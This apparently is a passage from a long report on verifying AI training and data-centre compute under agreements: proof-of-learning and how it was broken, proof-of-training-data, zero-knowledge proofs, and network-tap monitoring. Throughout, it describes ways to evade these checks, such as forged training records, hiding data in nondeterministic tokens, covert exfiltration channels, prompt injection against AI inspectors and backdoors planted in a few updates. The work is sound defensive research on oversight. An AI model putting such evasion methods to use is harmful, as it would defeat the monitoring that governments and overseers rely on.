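Without the first check, a thief could train a stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the check could distinguish the weights from random ones after only seven training steps on average.

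Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 12 steps (k = 12) and the verifier checks five of the intervals between checkpoints in each epoch (Q = 5), the verifier repeats 60 of the 390 steps, or about 15% of the training.

### Choosing the threshold

The verifier's weights rarely match the trainer's exactly because of rounding noise. The noise is worse in training than in inference because every step starts from the slightly different weights that the previous step produced. When Jia and colleagues repeated the whole ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights and the same data order, the two final models were 95.5% as far apart as two models trained independently. When they repeated single steps, the figure was 0.1%. The verifier therefore has to restart from the trainer's checkpoints and rerun only short segments. The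 threshold must satisfy:

```
largest error in an honest rerun  <  δ  <  distance between two

independently trained models
```

Checking the largest changes in the weights was meant to save work. Honest training usually moves the weights in small steps, but a forger who made up part of the record would probably need a large jump somewhere to reach the final weights.

Jia and colleagues also argued, from their analysis and experiments, that forging a record takes at least as much computation as honest training. A thief who has only the final weights could try to work backwards to a random start, but each backward step requires at least one gradient calculation, which is most of the work of a forward step, and several different paths can lead to the same weights.

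### Why forged records could pass

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* challenged the claim within a few months, in August 2021, by describing forged records that could pass verification with less work than training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that one of these attacks failed and that another succeeded only if the verifier used loose settings. But their own attacks succeeded under the original settings and took far less work. Several of the scheme's inventors, including Jia, co-wrote the 2022 paper.

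They identified three assumptions behind the scheme:

| Assumption | What Fang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| An honest rerun stays within a known error, so a fixed threshold separates honest steps from false ones | False. Forged records passed even when the verifier reran every segment |
| Checking some of the updates is as good as checking all of them | False for the largest updates. A forger who knew the rule could control which segments the verifier checked |
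| Knowing the final weights doesn't make a valid record cheaper to produce | Unknown. They found no practical attack, but proving that none exists would require solving open problems in learning theory |

The first failure comes from the tolerance for noise. The noise varies with the hardware, the software and the stage of training, so a fixed threshold that accepts the noisiest honest step is looser than it needs to be at most other steps. A forger can use this slack to pass the check without doing the training. A tighter threshold would reject some honest trainers, and nobody can model the noise well enough to know how tight the threshold can safely be.

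A tolerance is also riskier in proof-of-learning than when a verifier reruns an answer, because the forger supplies the weights at both ends of every segment. A verifier using TOPLOC or Token-DiFR starts from weights it already trusts.

Fang and colleagues suggest making the threshold proportional to the size of each update, which also limits how far the two updates can differ in direction. This stopped all attacks known at the time, but they couldn't prove it would stop others. The second failure is easier to fix, because the verifier can draw the segments at random after the trainer has committed to the record, though it still has to rerun enough segments to find the false ones.

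### Testing whether the model remembers its data

Proof-of-learning is meant to stop people who want to avoid the cost of training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address a different problem, where a company does all the training but lies about the data. They call a solution proof-of-training-data. Their work builds on Shavit's earlier scheme for monitoring AI chips.

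Their main test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers the text it has just trained on. The verifier measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts a text, and calculates:

```
memorization = average loss on text held out of training
             − loss on the text being tested
```

Suppose the loss on held-out text is 3.20 at two consecutive checkpoints. If the loss on a particular batch of training text falls from 3.20 to 3.12 between them, memorization has risen from 0 to 0.08. This suggests that the model trained on the batch between the two checkpoints.

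Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the model's memorization of the data used between two checkpoints was highest at the second checkpoint and then faded. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, and it was clearer in the largest one they tested, which has a billion weights. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

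The test can also estimate an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the trainer left out. The verifier measures how much the memorization of each text rose during the segment, and finds the level below which a tenth of the held-out texts fall. Texts that the trainer left out should behave like held-out texts, so about a tenth of them should also fall below this level. If only 3% of the claimed training texts do, the trainer left out at most about 30% of them. In the experiments, this limit was close to the true share for honestly trained segments.

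With a sample of 1% of the data, these tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run, so the verifier can test every segment and rerun only the suspicious ones. The tests detected records spliced together from two runs and records with invented checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the data to stop a trainer from designing data afterwards to fit the weights it wants. The trainer hashes every data point, combines the hashes with a short random number, and hashes the result. This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the trainer changes a single bit of the data, it gets a different order, which no longer fits the checkpoints.

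The memorization test can't detect undeclared training data, because the verifier has no text to test. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and rerunning the segment confirmed the addition. This worked with 5% extra data from a different source, computer code. But they acknowledge that a trainer who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments could escape detection. The method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or a small set of examples that plants a backdoor.

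The seed also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data, because the trainer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. And the verifier needs to see the data, the code and the weights, which few companies would willingly show to an outsider.

### Making two training runs identical

If the verifier can reproduce the weights exactly, it doesn't need a threshold. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieve this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* by having the trainer calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each operation's result to 32 bits. Different chips usually disagree only in the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding normally removes the difference.

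Rounding to 32 bits fails to make the two results match when the exact result lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. If the trainer and auditor were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer might get 2.499 and round down to 2, while the auditor gets 2.501 and rounds up to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice. The trainer must record the direction only near the halfway point, because copying it elsewhere can cause a mismatch. If the trainer had 2.001 and the auditor 1.999, both would normally round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1.

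With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for the image classifier ResNet-50 and for GPT-2. The trainer and the auditor can then store their checkpoints as hashes in a Merkle tree and use bisection to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. A judge repeats only the short stretch of training leading up to that checkpoint. To keep its errors low, proof-of-learning would have had to save the full weights at every step, which would have taken more than 140 times as much storage.

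The auditor still has to repeat the whole training run before it can start a dispute. This is reasonable for a customer who suspects a fault in a small fine-tuned model, but not for a routine check of a run that cost $100 million. The extra precision also requires more computation from the trainer. Gensyn's RepOps library avoids the rounding log, but it makes training several times slower.

### Newer ways to check a sample

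OVIG goes back to using a tolerance, but for gradients instead of weights, because the optimizer can hide a deviation. The optimizer is the program that turns gradients into weight changes, and it often limits or rescales the gradients. Su and colleagues also compare the whole spread of the differences, because a single distance could hide a large change to a few weights. They set the limits by running the declared training on different chips beforehand. The provider then trains the model and commits to its checkpoints, and a committee reruns randomly chosen intervals.

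OVIG was tested against skipped data, outdated gradients, lower precision, altered data, and an attacker who knew the limits and tried to change chosen answers while staying within them. None of these attacks succeeded. The last one succeeded in at least one setting against each of three earlier methods, including proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data. OVIG's computing overhead was 14.3%, not counting the initial calibration.

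Honest intervals failed less than 0.5% of the time under fixed training settings. The provider is paid only if every sampled interval passes, so if this is the rate for a single interval, an audit of 20 intervals could reject an honest provider almost 10% of the time in the worst case. The average failure rate was much lower. OVIG also relies on an honest majority in the committee, and it doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's stored data.

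*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the weights at every update. It multiplies the weights by fixed matrices to get a smaller set of numbers, hashes these, and adds the hash to a signed chain. An undeclared change must either show up in the fingerprint or affect many weights at once, and a change to many weights is easier to find by rerunning the update. The verifier reruns randomly chosen updates and checks that the final weights match a fingerprint in the chain. A client could use this match to connect the training record to the weights later used to answer its queries.

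Anyone with the chain can ask whether the trainer used a particular piece of data, such as a benchmark's test questions. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In a reference run with a 2-billion-weight model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. But the trainer runs the recording software on its own machines. The practical version protects the software by scrambling its code and assumes that the trainer can't extract or imitate it, though a determined company or government might well be able to.

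Random checks of updates, like random checks of answers, can easily miss a small number of bad ones. If the verifier reruns 1% of updates, someone who can plant a backdoor by altering ten updates has about a 90% chance of avoiding the reruns, although the fingerprints might still expose the change.

It is too early to call any of these replay schemes secure. Proof-of-learning also resisted every attack its inventors tried, before later work broke it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the detection of code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open problem. *PoLO* (2025) argues that ownership schemes based on logging and replaying have problems with privacy, overhead and forgery, and uses a chain of watermarks in the model instead.

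### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A cryptographic proof would remove both the tolerance and the need to show the verifier any data. Training is much harder to prove than inference because a training run is a very long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. Every step also includes a backward pass to calculate the gradients and an update to the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces the work from early measurements by Garg and colleagues to Kaizen, which combines the proofs of many steps into one.

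| System or source | What the proof covers | Model | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | 15 to 22 minutes | Measured |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds | Measured |
| Baker and colleagues | Full training with existing methods | Frontier model | About 500,000 times the cost of training | Estimate |
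| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Random samples from a full run | 405 billion weights | 2% to 10% extra for the trainer | Estimate |

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove a step, while Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for a batch of 16 inputs. The ResNet-20 run described earlier had 78,000 steps, so proving them one after another at 15 minutes each would take more than two years.

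Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by proving only the result of training. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the committed weights predict it. The auditor could also test how the model responds to harmful requests, or whether it predicts a particular document suspiciously well, which might mean the document was in the training data. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the training lasted. The proof is useful for checking a developer's claims about a model, but it isn't evidence of how the developer trained it, because a stolen copy would get the same score.

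Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that proofs could cover the training itself if they sampled it. Their design works like this:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the procedure.
2. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of selected activations in every layer at every step. Separate devices record the traffic between servers, so that the trainer can't invent a run that never took place.
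3. The auditor picks a step, part of the computation and some random positions. The trainer repeats the step and proves that the values at those positions are correct.

The proof covers the chip's actual floating-point arithmetic, not an integer version of it. If 1% of the numbers in a matrix are wrong, a sample of 4,605 numbers has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing all the errors. If only one number in 100,000 is wrong, the same sample finds an error less than 5% of the time. Each proof can also include a running total of operations, which would let a trainer show that it had stayed below a legal limit without revealing the model's design.

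The estimate of 2% to 10% depends mostly on the overhead of making training deterministic. This overhead comes from tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100 chips, but the estimate is for a 405-billion-weight model that Meta trained on 16,384 of them. The estimate also leaves out the extra overhead of deterministic training when several chips share a single matrix.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has demonstrated. VeriLoRA already proves a backward pass for a much larger model, so they presumably mean a proof of the floating-point calculation. Their design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, although they acknowledge that frontier developers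 increasingly rely on both.

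## Checking data centres under an AI agreement

Compute governance means controlling AI through the chips and data centres that it runs on. These are easier for a government to track than research ideas, because a frontier model needs thousands of expensive chips for months, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Rules about training alone may miss a lot, because developers have begun to scale up the computing used to run models as well as to first train them. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend on whether this extra inference serves customers or is part of a larger training programme inside the company.

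Rival states might one day agree to limit or pause such work. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may refuse to restrain itself if it can't tell whether the others are doing the same. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it.

Under an agreement between states, the cheater may be a state rather than a company. A company that secretly serves a 4-bit copy of a model wants to save money, so the risk of losing a large enough deposit deters it. A state may want a military or economic lead, and it has no deposit with a network to lose. It may also control the data centre's owner, guards and staff. Inspections carry a risk too, since a rival state's inspectors might want to steal the model's weights. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier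 AI* (2025) therefore lists protection for whistleblowers alongside audits, software records that are hard to falsify, and hardware that attests to what it did.

### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into two parts. The verifier has to check that the workloads an operator has declared are what the operator says they are, and that no large undeclared workloads exist. Each part has two tasks:

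| What the verifier must establish | Example of a violation | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models and outputs came from the declared computation | Training on forbidden data | Replay, cryptographic proofs |
| Declared models have the required properties | Releasing a model that failed a safety test | Running the test on the committed model |
| Known data centres did nothing else | Secret training on chips reported as idle | Network taps, power meters |
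| No large hidden data centres or collections of chips exist | An unregistered site | Intelligence work, whistleblowers, interviews |

Nearly all the methods in the earlier sections belong in the first row. Even a perfect proof of every declared answer would not address the last two rows.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could start on these three almost at once, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical layers could give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could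 get around them until much more research is done.

### Shavit's sampled chips

Much of this work goes back to *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. In his scheme, each AI chip occasionally stores a hash of the weights it is working on, and the chip's owner keeps a record of each training run. Inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips, and the owner has to show that every stored hash belongs to a training run that followed the rules. Proof-of-learning and the later memorization tests are ways of checking such a record.

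Sampling makes it practical to check data centres. Suppose an agreement covers a million registered chips and a secret training run uses 1% of them. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run.

The scheme needs a register of every chip, because inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about. It also needs logging that the owner can't switch off or falsify, so both sides have to trust each chip's own logs. Later designs are meant to avoid the second requirement.

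### Recording the traffic and keeping it on site

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that states could add to existing data centres. It is a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for others to attack. The design puts groups of servers behind a boundary that data can cross only over a monitored link. For inference, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips. The process works like this:

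1. A network tap copies everything that crosses the link and hashes it in small groups of packets. The tap doesn't interpret the contents, so its circuits can be very simple.
2. The hashes leave the site over an optical fibre. A glass splitter sends the same signal to the operator, who recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest stating what each stretch of hashes contains, such as the answer to a particular request.
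4. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random.
5. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated cluster in its own building, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
6. At least three computers, supplied by the operator, the verifier and a third party, separately check the hashes, rerun the work and compare it with the agreement's rules.
7. If the three verdicts match, the cluster releases an agreed minimum. By default this is only the list of hashes it checked, and after a violation it could be the hashes of the suspicious data.

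If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, or the three computers disagree, an investigation follows.

The hashes commit the operator to its record, and storing the data lets the verifier recheck that record years later with better software. A cheater would have to predict which tricks the later software will detect.

Replay can show which model produced an output, but a rule may also forbid certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. Detecting it requires reading and judging the text, and he suggests AI inspectors inside the isolated cluster for this. They would have to resist prompt injection, in which the text under inspection contains instructions meant to mislead the inspector.

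The rerun also has to be exact, because if honest reruns can differ in a few tokens, an operator can hide information in those tokens and send it out past the tap. Cankaya proposes keeping the fast kernels unchanged and logging what determines the rounding: the chip type, the weights, the layout across chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the service runs, and logging it takes one integer per pass. He has written a program that imitates the original order of additions for Qwen3 4B, a small model, but it isn't efficient yet.

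### Avoiding chips that both sides must trust

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to an obvious alternative, a special chip that both states inspect and then trust. Researchers have shown that a chip can be sabotaged by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon, which even an electron microscope can hardly detect. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to develop electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

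In his design, each side needs to trust only its own computer. Both sides must inspect the passive optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass and diodes that let light through in only one direction. These contain no logic that a manufacturer could tamper with, and inspectors can take one to a laboratory and cut it open.

Each side's trusted computer can then be small and slow, because it only has to compare outputs. It sends the inputs to a fast, ordinary AI chip that nobody has to trust, which reruns the model. The trusted computer then checks the chip's output against the one the operator claimed. The chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed output.

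The verifier's computer could still leak information by deliberately returning a wrong verdict, which blocks the release and so sends one bit to anyone watching. A thousand such faults would send 125 bytes, enough for a password or a short formula. The two sides would therefore agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, based on what he thinks governments and companies would accept. For a data centre with $10 billion of equipment, that means less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. His estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the traffic of requests and answers, but nobody has published figures for the traffic in and out of a large AI data centre.

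### What engineers have built so far

Many of the parts are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse's Frankfurt exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and around a hundred US telecommunications providers have similar probes for court-ordered surveillance. None of these devices has to withstand a hostile state that owns the building.

The engineering company Amodo Design is working on the harder parts. It has compared ways of tapping AI networks and is testing whether glass splitters work at the speeds of the links between AI servers. If they do, a verifier can watch the traffic inside a training cluster; if not, only the traffic at its edge. Amodo has also tried to wipe a server rack's memory in a way that an outsider can verify. The first test took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

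Other parts don't exist yet. The monitored link needs an active warden, a device that rewrites packets to remove signals hidden in their headers or timing. The best one so far runs on a programmable switch, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would need one with its functions fixed in the circuits. Nobody has built the complete system, so it hasn't been red-teamed.

An earlier MIRI overview with rough feasibility estimates (Scher, 2025) described research on AI verification as nascent. Political interest has grown since then. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that, given the state of verification tools, a treaty to pause training today would probably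 mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, the main use of verification technology is to allow the data centres to turn back on.

### Whether sampling can deter a state

The MIRI design treats the operator as a covert adversary, a term the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced for someone who cheats only if they expect to stay hidden. It doesn't try to make every violation impossible. The stake inequality applies to such a cheater too, with the penalty of exposure in place of slashing.

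Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the records are false. Repeated audits limit falsification much further. If the verifier makes 3,000 checks every month and the operator accepts at most a 5% chance of exposure over a year, the operator can falsify only about one record in 700,000. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, this is about a seventh of one chip's work, assuming each record stands for the same amount of computing and a rerun always exposes a false one.

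A state that must avoid detection gains very little from a monitored data centre. It may instead look for a flaw that defeats the check, and it can build a copy of the monitoring system to practise on in secret. Cankaya concedes this, but argues that the attack would have to beat several different layers at once, on every attempt, and produce records that will survive checks with future software.

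The consequences of being caught are harder to estimate than the chance of it. A company that is caught loses its stake, but a state may lose only the agreement, after which everyone resumes the race and the cheater keeps its head start. If the state values that head start more than the agreement, even certain detection won't deter it unless detection comes early enough to stop the project. This is a reason to check frequently rather than rely on examining old records years later.

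### Fault or fraud

A single failed check is supposed to be enough to expose a covert adversary, but it may have an innocent cause. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software can handle an unusual case incorrectly. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A verifier who excuses every mismatch as a malfunction lets cheaters use the same excuse, but if every mismatch is treated as a treaty violation, the agreement soon collapses. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

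The size of the problem depends on the false alarm rate. The upper limit from the Detent tests is 1 in 15,000. At that rate, the 36,000 checks in a year of monthly audits would produce two or three false alarms. An operator who falsified one record in 700,000 would add 0.05 mismatches a year on average, so a single mismatch would almost certainly be a fault rather than a falsified record.

The verifier could wait for ten mismatches in a year before investigating. An operator could then falsify about one record in 7,200, which would add five mismatches and usually leave the total below ten. In the example, that is roughly 14 chips' worth of work instead of a seventh of a chip, but 14 chips can't train a frontier model. The difficulty of attributing mismatches therefore looks more dangerous as a political problem than as a technical loophole, as long as honest mismatches stay this rare. Cankaya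 expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. At the same mismatch rate, there could be 67 false alarms a day from a million replays, so a treaty might work better with fewer checks.

His remedy is to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on a procedure that requires more disclosure at each stage and must end in a finding of either error or malice. He doesn't specify what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question. Under a useful rule that Baker and colleagues take from nuclear non-proliferation, the parties can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. An operator would then gain nothing by destroying the data behind a hash. But an honest operator whose storage failed would look just as guilty, so it would need backups.

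### Work that leaves no record

Random checks of declared records can't find work that nobody recorded. The taps help because they hash all the traffic on the monitored link, including any that the operator leaves out of its records. But they can't detect a computation that stays inside the boundary. An operator could train a model on a few hundred chips behind the tap, then try to get the result out without using the monitored link.

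Radio signals, power lines and sound can all carry data out of a building. Cankaya thinks that filters, enclosures and jamming could hold such channels below a few kilobits per second, which is much easier than closing them completely. This limit protects against stolen or smuggled weights much better than against secret research. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years to transmit. But an experiment that shows which of two training methods works better produces one bit of useful information, which an engineer can carry out of the building in their head.

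The verifier can also compare the work a data centre reports with the work it could have done. If a group of servers can produce a million tokens per second and the operator reports 700,000, the operator has to account for the other 30%. Power meters give a second estimate. But real servers rarely run at full capacity, so an operator can blame the shortfall on idle time or poor software. Baker and colleagues list calculating a workload's best possible efficiency, and the corresponding power use, as an open research problem.

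Memory challenges are a third option. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A server that is secretly keeping a half-trained model in that memory can't answer unless it has stored the random data elsewhere, in which case it answers more slowly. Reading local memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably measure this difference.

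### Allowing inference while training stops

A verifier who has to approve every kind of training faces all the problems of proof-of-learning, and the party that might forge the proofs is a state. Plan A, the policy proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would avoid most of these problems at first by pausing training and letting data centres run only approved models. It would add verified training later.

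Inference needs little data per answer. If the weights and code are frozen, anyone can reproduce an answer with a modest amount of computing and the input text, which takes up about 2 megabytes per million tokens. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose limits on the input, the output and the computation that connects them. A training run on a trillion tokens would exceed the data limit about a million times over. The trainer could split the run into small steps that each look like an answer, but each step would have to take in the result of the one before. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that result includes the weights and the optimizer's stored data, which total 10 to 20 terabytes, or at least five million times the permitted input.

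The verifier never has to read the code for this check. It only needs to know that a small input and a small computation gave the recorded output, so the rerun can take place on the operator's own machines without exposing the operator's secrets.

Plan A also includes cruder limits that don't depend on replay. Servers normally use a fast internal network to exchange model updates during training. Inspectors could remove it and limit each rack's ordinary connection to about 10 megabytes per second. A rack serving customers needs only a few megabytes per second, but sending one full 8-bit update of a trillion-weight model at the limit would take about 28 hours.

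Trainers can compress the updates and send them less often. About 20 groups of machines trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model, by exchanging heavily compressed updates every 30 steps. With the same compression, training a trillion-weight model would require about 46 minutes of sending updates for every five minutes of computing. That would slow training about tenfold, far less than Plan A needs. The AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's computing would stay unmonitored, so training in monitored data centres would have to become about a thousand times slower before the hidden machines were the larger problem. It is unclear whether such compression would work at all across the thousands of racks in a frontier data centre.

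*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes thresholds at which the limits would become effective. Wiping memory every few minutes would erase a new checkpoint before anyone could upload it. Rerunning enough of the output to bring hidden signals below 0.01% of the traffic would stop developers from smuggling out training data. Either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and developers might need at least a year to find a way around it, unless AI speeds up their research. Amodo's wipe took a day. Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes for ordinary memory and hours for solid-state drives, so racks without such drives would come closer to the threshold.

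Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the isolated cluster. The verifier needs only hundreds or thousands of proofs per audit, and FlashProve could prove a thousand windows of text in under three hours on one chip. But the data centre would have to serve the integer version of the model.

### Doubts about putting inference first

On 1 December 2026, Lui, in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautioned against betting entirely or mostly on checking only inference, both technically and politically. She says verifying training is arguably harder technically but would let some training continue under agreed limits, such as a cap on the number of operations. She doesn't consider inference-only verification useless or recommend rushing into training verification instead.

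That difference affects how long an agreement could last. A pause that permits only frozen models also rules out retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw. Companies and governments that want better models would press for exceptions from the start, and the verifier could not check what happened under them. A reply in the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until training verification is ready. Such an audit can measure what a model can do, but it may miss a backdoor.

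The plan also needs a clearer line between inference and training than exists. Generating text for reinforcement learning is inference, so an operator could run an approved model on declared machines, pass every replay, and send the text to a small hidden site that trains on it. Ord draws the relevant distinction, between serving customers and feeding a training programme. Telling them apart requires evidence of where the outputs go, which a rerun can't provide.

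### Auditing how companies divide their computing

A less ambitious proposal would start with companies and include states later. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI developers publish how they divide their computing and that an independent auditor verify the figures. A regulator or the company itself could then cap the share used to make AI more capable. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) considers verified disclosures the first step towards nearly any slowdown, because a company can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

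The company logs every workload with its type, user, chip type, time and, where relevant, the model and data. Because chips differ, it converts chip hours into a common unit. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs. Work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. In the proposal's illustrative disclosure, capabilities work takes 66% of the computing and customers get 19%. After a slowdown, those shares change to 20% and 51%.

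The company would publish such figures perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. A project's chance of being chosen is proportional to the computing it used, so the draw works like a spot-check. If 10% of the computing in this class were really capabilities work, 30 draws would include some of it 96% of the time, but if the share were 2%, they would do so only 45% of the time. The auditor would also have to recognise the work from a description that the company wrote.

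Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. With additional measures, they think the error could stay at about 6% despite that motive. Their main example is a cap of 15%. If the error is six percentage points, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. This would weaken the slowdown but not cancel it. The attacks that worry them most include capabilities work on computers outside the company and capabilities work under another label, both of which can happen without anyone explicitly lying.

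The proposal relies on the law, whereas the MIRI design relies on physics. Companies would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. That liability gives directors a reason to investigate their own staff, but it doesn't protect against a government that orders its companies to lie.

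They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI research, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up a more durable system, such as Plan A. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

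### Hidden and scattered machines

All of these systems monitor only buildings that the verifier knows about. If the world had 20 million high-end AI chips and just 0.1% of them escaped monitoring, that would be 20,000 chips. Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of chips for several months as large-scale.

Finding such chips is mostly a job for intelligence agencies, with help from satellite images and public records. Staff might also report a secret data centre. If it employed 200 people and each had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 87%. A state would choose loyal staff and tell few of them what the building was for, so the real figure could be much lower. Whistleblowers also need protection from the state they expose, which is hard to arrange from abroad.

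Scattered machines are harder to detect than a single large site, because none of them needs an unusual building or power supply. Training across them is slow because they must exchange a lot of data, which is also why bandwidth limits work, but Covenant-72B shows it is possible for models below the frontier. Inference is much easier to scatter, since each group of machines can hold its own copy of the model and answer requests independently.

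A taxonomy published in September 2026 covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI at inference time. Fifteen of the twenty have commercial foundations, but none is adequate against a capable state that deploys the models itself.

Better verification could still change export rules. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If sellers could verify how buyers used the chips, they might be able to sell them under conditions instead. Baker and colleagues also warn that monitoring can expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

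The same techniques could also help the owners of unregistered chips. A client who can check an answer with a shared seed or a proof doesn't need to know who ran the model or where. The owner of an unregistered chip could therefore earn money by selling valid answers on a network of strangers' machines. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require each provider to link its answers to a registered machine, and attestation alone can't show where that machine is.
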